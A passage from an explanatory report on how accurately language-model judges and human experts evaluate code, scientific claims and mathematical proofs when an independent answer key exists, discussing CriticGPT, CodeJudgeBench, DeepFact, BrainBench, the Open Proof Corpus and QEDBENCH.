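Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced much fuller critiques than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Raters preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, which is no better than CriticGPT did alone. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also reports that some contractors made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented.

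CriticGPT then reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down "flawless" answers as severely only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a critique can persuade people even when it is wrong, so the figure does not show how many "flawless" ratings were mistaken. These answers had no independent key.

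One experiment in the paper's appendix did use tests to determine the correct answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. This fits the result on CodePrefBench. In 2024, models were good at noticing a misused library or a known vulnerability but bad at following an unfamiliar algorithm through to its result.

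### Judge models since 2024

Several generations of models have come out since these two studies. The clearest advance came with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 judge models, none of which could run code, on 5,352 pairs of one right and one wrong candidate. The problems came from programming competitions held between May 2023 and April 2025. Depending on the pair, the judge chose between two programs, two repairs of a broken program, or two proposed test cases, each an input with its expected output. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the candidates, so the errors were often subtle.

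Reasoning models did consistently better than the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat models up to nearly nine times its size that had been trained specifically as judges. Test cases were the hardest to judge. When the researchers sorted the pairs by how many of the strongest judges got them right, 59% of the test-case pairs were in the hardest class, compared with about 40% of the others. To judge a test case, a model has to work out what a correct program would return for a given input, the kind of step-by-step tracing that the judges of 2024 failed at.

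All the judges scored lower on these pairs than on the coding problems in earlier benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already nearly perfect on the coding problems in one of those benchmarks, JudgeBench. A judge of that generation would probably also outscore the programmers on CodePrefBench's short exercises, but Jiang and colleagues compared models only with one another. The other two 2025 studies of correctness, described below, had no human judges for that task either. The programmers' 84.9% can therefore be compared only with the model scores of 2024, not with a newer judge's score on different problems.

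Judges do worse when they see one program at a time and have to say whether it is correct. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave eight models 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions and checked the verdicts against test suites. The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, by then an old model. Its kappa with the test results was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, hardly better than chance. It accepted 72% of the working Java functions but 50% of the broken ones. It was stricter in Python, accepting 46% of the working functions and 35% of the broken ones. Its balanced accuracy was 61% for Java and about 56% for Python.

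In a follow-up experiment in the same study, the researchers used a tool to insert a random bug into each of 332 working functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. The two models then rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. GPT-4-turbo had rejected a far smaller share of naturally broken code, so planted bugs may make a judge look better than it would on ordinary mistakes. Some of these rejections may not have come from understanding the bug. When the researchers rewrote the same functions without changing what they do, for example by renaming a variable, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones.

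The wording of the request can greatly change a judge's verdicts. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) showed three models more than 700 correct programs and asked whether each met its specification. On one set of exercises, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% when it only had to answer yes or no, 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11.0% when it had to explain and then fix any fault. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell less, from 78.0% to 67.0%. Jin and Chen think that a request for a fix leads the model to assume that something is broken. They also tried a prompt that asks the model to describe what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4%. But every program in the study was correct, so a judge that approved everything would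 have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the new prompt made GPT-4o more accurate or merely more lenient.

### Biases that tests can expose

When tests determine the correct answer, researchers can vary how they present the code and see whether the judge's accuracy changes. The simplest variation is to swap the order of the two candidates. In CodeJudgeBench, this alone substantially changed some judges' accuracy. Accuracy also varied with which model had written the code.

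The evidence on whether code comments help judges is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained small judge models on code without comments, then put the comments back for the test. Accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one judge and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another, perhaps because a confident comment makes faulty code look sound. But Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better when they saw the full answer, with its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code. The lack of comments in Liu and colleagues' training data may explain some of the difference.

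Crupi and colleagues tested whether judges' ratings depended on who wrote the code. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code more than other models' code, but the difference was negligible. They also report that all eight judges underrated human-written code and overrated model-written code. This is partly because every human-written function in the study passed its tests, so judges could only underrate it, while many model-written functions failed and could be overrated.

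Comparing only functions that pass is fairer. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 28% of all passing Java functions, including the human-written ones, so it seems to have been harsher on human code. The gap may still exaggerate the bias, because the functions that models wrote correctly were probably simpler and therefore easier to judge.

If judge models favour model-written code, that bias would have lowered their scores on CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, where the right answer is always the human-written program, and raised them on its security pairs, where GPT-4o wrote the secure version. Nobody has measured how large either effect was.

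### Bugs in real projects

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examined 2,315 snippets of code that GPT models had written in real conversations with programmers. Static analysers and manual inspection found 56 vulnerabilities. When shown the affected files, GPT-4.1 detected 46 of the vulnerabilities and the newer GPT-5 detected 44, a difference well within chance. As with planted bugs, these figures give the share of known faults found and don't measure false alarms.

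A project's own history can also supply an answer key. If programmers later have to repair a patch (a proposed change to a program), the repair is evidence that the patch contained a bug. *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on the news site LWN, describes such a test of Sashiko, a model-based patch reviewer. Sashiko caught about half of the bugs in patches that people had accepted and later had to fix. This evidence is second-hand, and the test can't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers. They score zero by design, because the test leaves out every bug they caught before accepting a patch.

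In its work on code review after CriticGPT, OpenAI writes that its earlier research was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. Its newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code, both of which OpenAI considers necessary. With these tools, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms. However, a judge that can run the code can produce part of the answer key itself, so its score no longer shows how well it judges by reading.

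### What passing the tests leaves open

A test suite can be badly wrong about whether code is correct. Before using their benchmark, Crupi and colleagues checked the test suites for its 460 problems. In 59 cases, the reference solution failed its own tests. In another 27, a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value such as zero, passed. They discarded all 86, almost a fifth of the total. Among the remaining problems, they still found a few incorrect functions that passed, so a judge that correctly rejected them lost points.

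The other keys measure less than their names suggest. In one of CodePrefBench's efficiency pairs, both programs look for a duplicate in a list. One copies part of the list at every step, which is slow, but stops as soon as it finds a duplicate. It counts as the faster program because the test list has a duplicate near the start, but on a list without duplicates the other program could be faster. A program counts as secure once the analyser flags nothing, although it may contain a weakness the analyser doesn't check for.

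The tests in these studies did not measure whether code suits its project. A function can return the right median for every list and still duplicate an existing function or ignore the team's conventions. Missing context also causes judges to make mistakes about correctness. When Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of broken functions that judges had accepted, they traced 32% of the mistakes to the judge not knowing about other code that the function needed to use.

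Readability has no independent answer key, and programmers often disagree about which program they would rather use. The remaining 145 items in CodePrefBench rely on such preferences. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of answers to 309 coding tasks and asked three programmers which answer they would use. They kept only the pairs without conflicting choices, fewer than half of the total. Even on these, the best model agreed with the programmers 71.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues note that both programs often had merits, so the human choice was one reasonable judgment among several.

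Clear criteria can make such opinions more consistent. Crupi and colleagues had nine people with computing degrees rate short written summaries of functions, using detailed guidelines. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa), was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python on whether a summary covered what the code does, and 0.62 and 0.56 on whether it was easy to read and understand. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python on coverage, but only 0.29 and 0.44 on ease of reading.

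## Experiments on scientific claims with hidden known answers

To check a scientific claim, a reader has to find the relevant papers, read them closely and decide whether they support the claim as written. Unlike code, the claim can't be tested by running it. Researchers can measure how well experts and judge models check such claims by planting errors in them, as they do in code.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used this method on deep research reports, which are long literature reviews that AI systems write after searching the web. One report can contain hundreds of checkable claims. The judge models are agents, meaning they can search for and read papers before giving a verdict.

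### Specialists working in their own field

The experts were doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each was first author of at least one peer-reviewed paper in their area. Huang and colleagues chose students over professors because senior researchers in a pilot study were often less attentive to fine details. The test set contains 15 reports, three per expert, which implies that there were only five experts.

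Each expert wrote six research questions in their own speciality. Three AI systems (OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's Gemini Deep Research and an open system running on Qwen-32B) produced two reports each, and the expert picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The researchers then sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered to the report's argument or that an agent had flagged as probably wrong.

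For each claim, the expert decided whether the scientific literature supported it, contradicted it or left the matter open. A claim counted as false if any detail in it was false. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive the full amount.

Having several experts check each report worked badly in the pilot. Someone who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, a neighbouring topic. Second annotators also tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

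### The 143 hidden claims

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 had answers that the researchers had fixed in advance. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from a report, following a list of mistakes they had seen AI systems make. There were three broad kinds:

- **Errors in collecting evidence.** A report credited one paper with a finding about how antibiotic resistance spreads and a second paper with a finding about how long it persists. The altered sentence swapped the two papers.
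- **Errors in analysis.** The original gave about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells in typical soils. The altered version gave one per 300.
- **Errors in generalising.** In a study of 245 people learning a language on Duolingo, perseverance was "among the factors" linked to better listening scores. The altered sentence made it the primary factor and said that motivation and age had little influence.

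The other 23 hidden claims were sound. Huang and colleagues picked sentences that cited a source and made one narrow point, such as a specific statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the source supported each sentence.

About a month after the main study, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with the intended answer in all but one case (99.3%). This is good evidence that the answer key is right, although errors are much easier to recognise after someone has pointed them out.

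### What the 60.8% measures

Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence. They would have scored higher by rejecting every claim, since 84% were false.

Most of the experts' 56 mistakes must have been false claims that they accepted, because there were only 23 sound claims they could have wrongly rejected. They therefore missed at least 33 of the inserted errors, and as many as 56 if they judged every sound claim correctly. This puts the share they missed between 28% and 47%, probably closer to 47%, since the sound claims were meant to be easy to confirm.

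Part of the explanation may be that the experts expected most claims to be true. Only 27% of the test claims without an inserted error were unsupported, even though the sampling favoured risky ones. People who mostly read sound claims have reason to accept one that seems plausible.

The specialists also had limited time. The benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, including 323 from computer science reports that the team's own annotators checked. That is about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of the study, whereas a difficult claim can take hours. The 60.8% figure reflects how specialists perform in paid labelling. The same people might do far better when preparing a review article, with a week to spend on one paragraph.

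### How a model challenges a label

Huang and colleagues then let agents dispute the experts' labels, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. An agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its evidence and reasoning.
2. If the verdict matches the current label, the label stands.
3. If it doesn't, the expert compares the agent's reasoning with the reasoning behind the current label.
4. If the agent has the stronger case, the expert changes the label. Otherwise the label stays.
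5. The researchers score the agent only after this, against the revised labels.

The experts did not know how good each agent was, and their instructions warned them that both the agent's verdicts and their own earlier labels contained mistakes.

The three audit rounds used successively stronger agents. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose open-source system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second was DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers built for this task, running on the same model. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches for papers and summarises them, then queries each paper further for details missing from the summary. The third was DeepFact-Eval running on the newer GPT-5.

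The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% (130 of 143) after the third. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so by the end of the third round the experts must have found at least 107 of the 120 inserted errors. Working alone, they had found at most 87, so the improvement can't have come only from judging the sound claims more accurately.

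The experts examined 361 claims in the first audit, 247 in the second and 182 in the third. The three audits together took about a third of the experts' total time, and the original labelling took the rest.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the project for general readers, attributes the gain to the difference between the two tasks. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two arguments. This explanation is plausible, but the auditors also looked at the same claims a second, third and fourth time. The study had no group of experts who re-examined their labels without an agent's evidence, so it can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the extra time. Because most of the hidden claims were false, experts who simply became more suspicious would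 also have scored higher.

### When the expert and the agent disagreed

Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of who was right before and after an audit. Its totals match those from the first round. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Hidden claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 | 44.8% |
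| wrong | right | right | 32 | 22.4% |
| right | wrong | right | 19 | 13.3% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The agent was right on 104 claims, or 73%, compared with 61% for the experts alone. After seeing the agent's evidence, the experts were right on 115, or 80%.

On 40 claims, the agent was right and the expert wrong. The experts accepted the correction in 32 of these cases and kept their mistake in the other eight. On another 23 claims, the expert was right and the agent wrong, and the experts kept their correct answer 19 times and let the agent mislead them four times. Altogether, they settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly, or 81%. If they had deferred to the agent every time, they would have ended at 73%.

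The procedure could not help with the 16 claims that both got wrong, so an auditor who settled every dispute correctly would still have finished the round at 127 of 143, or 89%. A higher score requires someone to bring new evidence, which is why the later rounds depended on stronger agents.

These data also allow a rare check on the correction formula for imperfect keys. The expert and the agent gave the same verdict on 80 of the 143 claims, so using the experts' original labels as the key would have put the agent's accuracy at 56%, 17 points below its accuracy on the independent key. Their errors were almost independent, since both were wrong on 16 claims and chance alone would have produced about 15.3. Even so, with agreement of 56% and a key that is 60.8% accurate, the formula gives the agent an accuracy of 77% instead of 73%. With such a poor key, less than one extra shared error in 143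 claims shifts the estimate by almost five points.

The agent led the unaided experts by 17 claims, and there appear to have been five of these experts. Some of that lead could come from the agent being more willing to reject claims, which helps when 84% of them are false. The results are stronger evidence that experts miss many errors than that this agent was the better judge.

### The stronger agents

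On the full test set of 621 claims, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. SmolAgents, the first agent, scored 68.8%. About 59% of these claims are supported, so the base rate explains much less of these scores than of the scores on the hidden claims.

The answer key is weaker, however, because for most of the 621 claims the correct answer is whatever the experts decided after three audits, and these same agents supplied the arguments. If an agent persuaded an expert of something false, the false answer counts in the agent's favour. The 87.2% also can't be compared with the experts' 90.9%, which covers only the hidden claims.

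The first two agents both ran on GPT-4.1, so the difference between them still suggests that how an agent searches and reads matters a good deal, apart from which model it uses. Four older fact-checking programs, which break a sentence into small facts and mostly look for matching snippets of text, scored between 52.5% and 58.5% with GPT-4.1, no better than answering "supported" every time. A judgment about a research report often depends on details scattered through a paper, and a program that retrieves only a few sentences will miss them.

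DeepFact-Eval makes its own mistakes. One report stated that some researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts. The agent accepted the claim because another paper described the researchers' work in just those words. The human annotator rejected it because the researchers had used existing language models as judges and had not trained any reward models. In another case, the agent correctly confirmed which datasets a study had used and that a model had judged the answers, but missed that the report had put one dataset in the wrong category.

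Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the expert auditor with an agent. One agent examined another's verdicts and settled their disagreements, and the result was always more accurate on the hidden claims than the audited agent alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker or the reverse. They conclude that an audit depends more on the available evidence than on the auditor's skill in weighing it. If so, much of the improvement from expert audits might have come from adding a second set of evidence.

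Requiring a human and an agent auditor to agree before changing a label raised accuracy after the second round from 86% to 88% but lowered it slightly after the third, from 90.9% to 90.2%. The rule blocked some bad changes but also some good ones.

Checking a claim with DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 cost about $1.16. At $30 an hour, 25 minutes of an expert's time costs about $12.50.

### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

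The researchers based the inserted errors on real failures, and the reports also contained natural errors of the same kinds. One report said that a trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The press release it cited was about other studies and did not mention PILLAR, which was still running. Another report presented a correlation between students' emotions in general and their engagement as a finding about positive emotions such as hope.

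Many naturally occurring problems are less clear-cut, though. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects in uncertain conditions. The expert read recent surveys of the field and marked the claim as inconclusive, because the surveys praised the method without showing that it was better than the alternatives. No single source refutes such a sentence, and two specialists could reasonably disagree about it. Inserted errors can be checked against the original, which makes a clean answer key possible, but they leave out much of what makes scientific judgment hard.

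Inserted errors may also be harder to find in some respects. Someone who inserts an error carefully can leave the rest of the sentence intact, whereas a finding invented by a system may show signs of error in several places. In two of the three published examples, the original sentence ends with a link to its source and the altered one does not, so a reader would have had to find the source another way, though the missing link might also arouse suspicion.

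The selection at least avoided one bias of the CriticGPT experiment, where contractors had to look for bugs that a model had missed. Huang and colleagues describe no such filter for their inserted errors. However, a language model had to approve each sound claim before it entered the set. That probably made the sound claims easier for other models to judge correctly, but they are only 23 of the 143.

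The experts' accuracy on natural errors is unknown. When they relabelled ordinary claims a month later, with all the agents' evidence in view, they gave the same answer as before 92.7% of the time. This consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the answers were correct, because an expert persuaded by a bad argument may be persuaded by it again.

### Telling real neuroscience results from altered ones

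An earlier experiment, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), took its answers from published findings. Its test, BrainBench, used 200 abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or altering the roles of two brain regions. The rest of the abstract stayed the same, and both versions made sense. The task was to pick the real abstract by judging which result was more likely given the background and methods.

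The 171 neuroscientists, most of them doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, averaged 63.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The models averaged 81.4%, and each of them beat the human average. When the researchers counted only answers from the fifth of participants who rated their expertise highest on each item, human accuracy rose to just 66.2%.

The human figure is the accuracy of individual neuroscientists. If their errors were independent and every item were equally hard, a majority vote of three would be right about 70% of the time, and matching the models would take a panel of 11. In practice, some items are hard for everyone, so even a large panel might not match them.

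The models did not read the two abstracts and state which was real. Luo and colleagues calculated how probable each model found each text, using a measure called perplexity. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For a text of *t* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ) / t)

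If the model gives every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. A lower perplexity means the model gave the tokens higher probabilities on average. The researchers counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

A model could score well on this test by noticing clumsy editing instead of predicting the result, but two checks make that less likely. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they must also have been using the background and methods. The results were similar for a second set of items altered by GPT-4 rather than by a person.

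The models might also have seen the real abstracts in training. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any large training set, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, when the test was run on models with known training data, scientific articles from the training set scored about the same as articles outside it. The test can therefore rule out word-for-word memorisation, but it can't show that an article was absent from the training data. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. They might have done better on the early ones if those papers had been more likely to reach the training data as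 preprints.

Humans and models also found different items difficult. Their difficulty rankings had an average correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between pairs of models. A neuroscientist would therefore add more independent information to a model's judgments than a second model would, even though the neuroscientist is less accurate.

A later study makes the result look less like scientific reasoning. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience publications, using three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 design. Some models learned from ordinary text and others from the same text with its characters in reverse order. On BrainBench, with the test items reversed too, the backward models did at least as well as the forward ones. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matched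 the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them.

Language models can apparently beat neuroscientists at this task using only statistical regularities in the literature. This ability is useful for planning experiments, but, like guessing a senator's party, it is quite different from grading an answer. The first study also found that chat models, which developers usually use as judges, did worse than the same models before conversational training.

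## Studies whose key is the experts' own consensus

Researchers rarely have an independent key for a whole mathematical proof, or for every statement in a hospital summary, so they rely on experts' verdicts. The formulas given earlier can estimate a judge's accuracy from its agreement with those experts, if the formulas' assumptions hold.

### Grading olympiad proofs

A program can check the final answer to a competition problem, but a right answer may come from a flawed argument. Dekoninck and colleagues read the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model whose final answers were usually right, and found a correct proof in only 59.5% of its answers. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, so people had to read them.

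The Open Proof Corpus holds 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Thirteen graders marked the proofs correct or incorrect over four weeks. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or had reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least five of the olympiad's seven points, which allowed for a minor error.

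Some of the flaws are easy to miss. One model tried to prove that a certain sum was at least 2. It showed that the sum was at least 3 − *S*/3, where *S* is another quantity, and that *S* was at least 3. It then set *S* = 3 to get the bound of 2. But a larger *S* makes 3 − *S*/3 smaller, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

About 10% of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. The paper lists this figure as the human score, next to the judge models' scores, although it measures agreement between two graders, not the accuracy of either. The 5% error rate per grader mentioned earlier comes from this figure and assumes that the graders' errors are independent.

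The judge models graded 292 proofs, of which the human graders had accepted 36%. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3% of them in a single attempt, and on 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority counted. If the graders are right 94.9% of the time, the correction formula gives GPT-5's majority verdict an accuracy of

(0.908 + 0.949 − 1) / (2 × 0.949 − 1) ≈ 95.4%

| Rater | Agreement with a grader | Implied accuracy | Range |
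|---|---|---|---|
| A second grader | 90.4% | 94.9% | 93.5% to 96.4% |
| GPT-5, majority of five | 90.8% | 95.4% | 91.7% to 99.1% |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 89.3% | 93.7% | 89.8% to 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, majority of five | 88.1% | 92.4% | 88.3% to 96.5% |

The ranges come from putting the ends of the paper's 95% confidence intervals through the same formulas. The models' ranges were calculated with the graders' accuracy fixed at 94.9%, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. On these data, GPT-5 could be a little better or a little worse than the graders. Older models without long reasoning were far behind. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have got by rejecting every proof.

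The calculation also assumes that graders reject good proofs as often as they accept bad ones. They probably don't, because most of their disagreements arose when one of them overlooked an error. If overlooking errors were their only kind of mistake, each grader would still misjudge about 5% of all proofs, all of them flawed proofs that the grader accepted. These would make up about 8% of the flawed proofs.

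The assumption that errors are independent matters more. If both graders are wrong on the same 2 of every 100 proofs, and GPT-5 and a grader are also both wrong on 2 of every 100, the same agreement figures imply an accuracy of about 93% for the graders and 94% for GPT-5. Each additional shared error per 100 proofs lowers both estimates by another percentage point.

One reason to suspect shared errors here is that, after the first several hundred proofs, graders saw a summary of each proof by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Each summary came with a list of up to four possible problems but no verdict. Graders reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. But two graders who read the same summary may both miss a flaw it omits, and GPT-5 may miss some of the same flaws as o4-mini.

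Dekoninck and colleagues checked for bias by comparing how often o4-mini, acting as a judge, agreed with the graders before and after the change. They found no significant difference. This is some evidence that the graders didn't simply adopt the model's opinions, but it can't show whether two graders were now missing the same flaws.

Each test proof was labeled by one grader, or sometimes two, so GPT-5 was compared mostly with individual opinions, as a second grader would be, and gained no advantage from a panel vote. However, the two scores come from different proofs. The 90.4% covers every proof in the corpus with two graders, and about a fifth of those date from a pilot phase, before the team had settled the grading rules. Agreement between graders may have been higher under the final rules.

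GPT-5 had also written none of the proofs, which probably helped it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini were worse at grading their own proofs than other models' proofs. The human graders had the official solution when there was one, but giving it to GPT-5 as well made no real difference (89.0% with it, 89.3% without).

The majority verdict matched the human label less often, 84.0% of the time, on 560 proofs from the Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates. The graders' 90.4% covers the whole corpus, so it doesn't show whether people also find these proofs harder to grade.

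Dekoninck and colleagues call the best models human-level judges, which seems right for yes-or-no grading of school olympiad proofs. But the labels can't show whether GPT-5 grades better than the people who wrote them.

### Ranking models and grading single proofs

A Google DeepMind team reported results that look better but drew a more cautious conclusion from them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. Experts graded 840 proofs by 14 models on the olympiad's scale from 0 to 7. An automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the same proofs, with a reference solution and grading guidelines in its prompt. The correlation between its grades and the experts' was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

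These correlations compare each model's average grade, not the grades of single proofs. Suppose the automatic grader gave every proof 2 points too many or too few, at random. Over 30 proofs, most of these errors would cancel, leaving a typical error of less than 0.4 points in a model's average. The experts' averages for the 14 models on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points, so the ranking would hardly change. A grader that gave every proof exactly one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, across 170 of Google's internal systems, perhaps because many of them were similar in ability.

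In a separate test, Luong and colleagues had language models grade 1,000 single proofs that experts had also graded. The models placed each proof in one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would match the experts 25% of the time. The best judge, o3, matched them 54.0% of the time.

This result conflicts with the Open Proof Corpus less than it seems to. A judge that calls an almost correct proof correct is marked wrong here, but the corpus's five-point rule would usually count that judgment as right. The judges in this test also lacked the reference solution and guidelines that the automatic grader had.

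Even with that help, the automatic grader sometimes missed serious logical errors and marked down correct solutions that used an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues used expert grades for all their main results on proofs. They recommend using the automatic grader alongside human checking when an individual proof's grade has to be right.

### University mathematics

Judges disagreed with experts more often on university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems in ten subjects, from differential equations to graph theory. All 48 experts had at least taken doctoral coursework, and each graded only problems in the fields they published in. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They scored each proof from 0 to 1 and passed the 67.7% that scored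 0.9 or more.

Seven judge models then graded the same proofs. The table shows three of these models. The last column and the number of wrong rejections by two of the judges can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed | Failed, of those the experts passed | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
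| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |

A judge that passed every proof would agree with the experts on 67.7% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick did little better. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but it agreed with them on fewer proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro did. DeepSeek-V3's wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel in its pass rate, much as grading errors cancel in a model's average score.

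The experts could have been wrong in some of these cases. Expert error is a more plausible explanation when the judge fails a proof they passed, because the judge may have spotted something they overlooked. When experts fail a proof, they mark where the error is, and people are more likely to overlook a real error than to mark one that isn't there. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs the experts failed, and expert error is unlikely to explain most of those disagreements.

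Some of them may be disputes about how serious a flaw is, since a largely sound proof with a real gap scores 0.75 and fails. Others are plain errors. In one problem about arbitrary graphs (networks of points and lines), models assumed without justification that the graph was finite, and so could finish the argument. The experts penalised unjustified assumptions like this, while the judges often gave credit for a persuasive structure.

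The direction of the disagreements also varied by subject. In combinatorics, most of the judges were too generous by the experts' standard. In complex analysis, several were too strict, because they required steps that specialists regard as routine and leave out. Specialists who accept an omitted step and judges that require it are applying different conventions. Neither is making a mistake, so no formula for errors in the key can correct for the difference.

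Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs for relying on advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had not used the stricter rubric, so following it closely should have lowered the correlation more, which suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro largely did not apply it.

GPT-5.2 Pro is newer than GPT-5, but its 82% is well below GPT-5's 91% in the Open Proof Corpus. The pass mark probably explains part of the gap. It is 0.9 here and about 0.7 in the corpus, so leniency lowers a judge's score more here. The level of the mathematics may also matter, since GPT-5's 84% on undergraduate Putnam proofs is close to the result here. The quality of the key is unlikely to explain the gap, because second opinions and adjudication should have made it more accurate than the labels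 of single graders. All the judges in these three studies came out before 2026, so current models may do considerably better.

### Replacing the graders with a proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean could replace the experts' votes, but someone has to write the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the expert labour this takes limits the size of datasets of formal proofs.

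Models can do some of this work. In 2025, the best formal prover in Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison solved less than 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a sample of them in ordinary prose. Seed-Prover had already reached 50% in formal language by working through each problem in many steps. As formal provers improve, keys of this kind become easier to produce.

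But Lean can only show that the formal proof is valid and the theorem true, while a grader has to decide whether the prose argument is complete. The translator may repair a gap in the prose, in which case Lean accepts the formal version of a proof that a careful grader should fail. And if the translation fails, the prose may still be right.

### Checking hospital summaries against patients' records

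Clinicians often disagree about whether a patient's record supports a statement. When researchers settle those disagreements by vote, the answer key is only a consensus, even though it is based on a source record.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, took the records of 100 patients from a public database of intensive-care notes. Each record came with a clinician's summary of the hospital stay, and they had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a second one. They split both summaries into sentences and, separately, into "atomic claims", each stating a single fact. Three clinicians then marked every statement as supported by the record, not supported, or not addressed.

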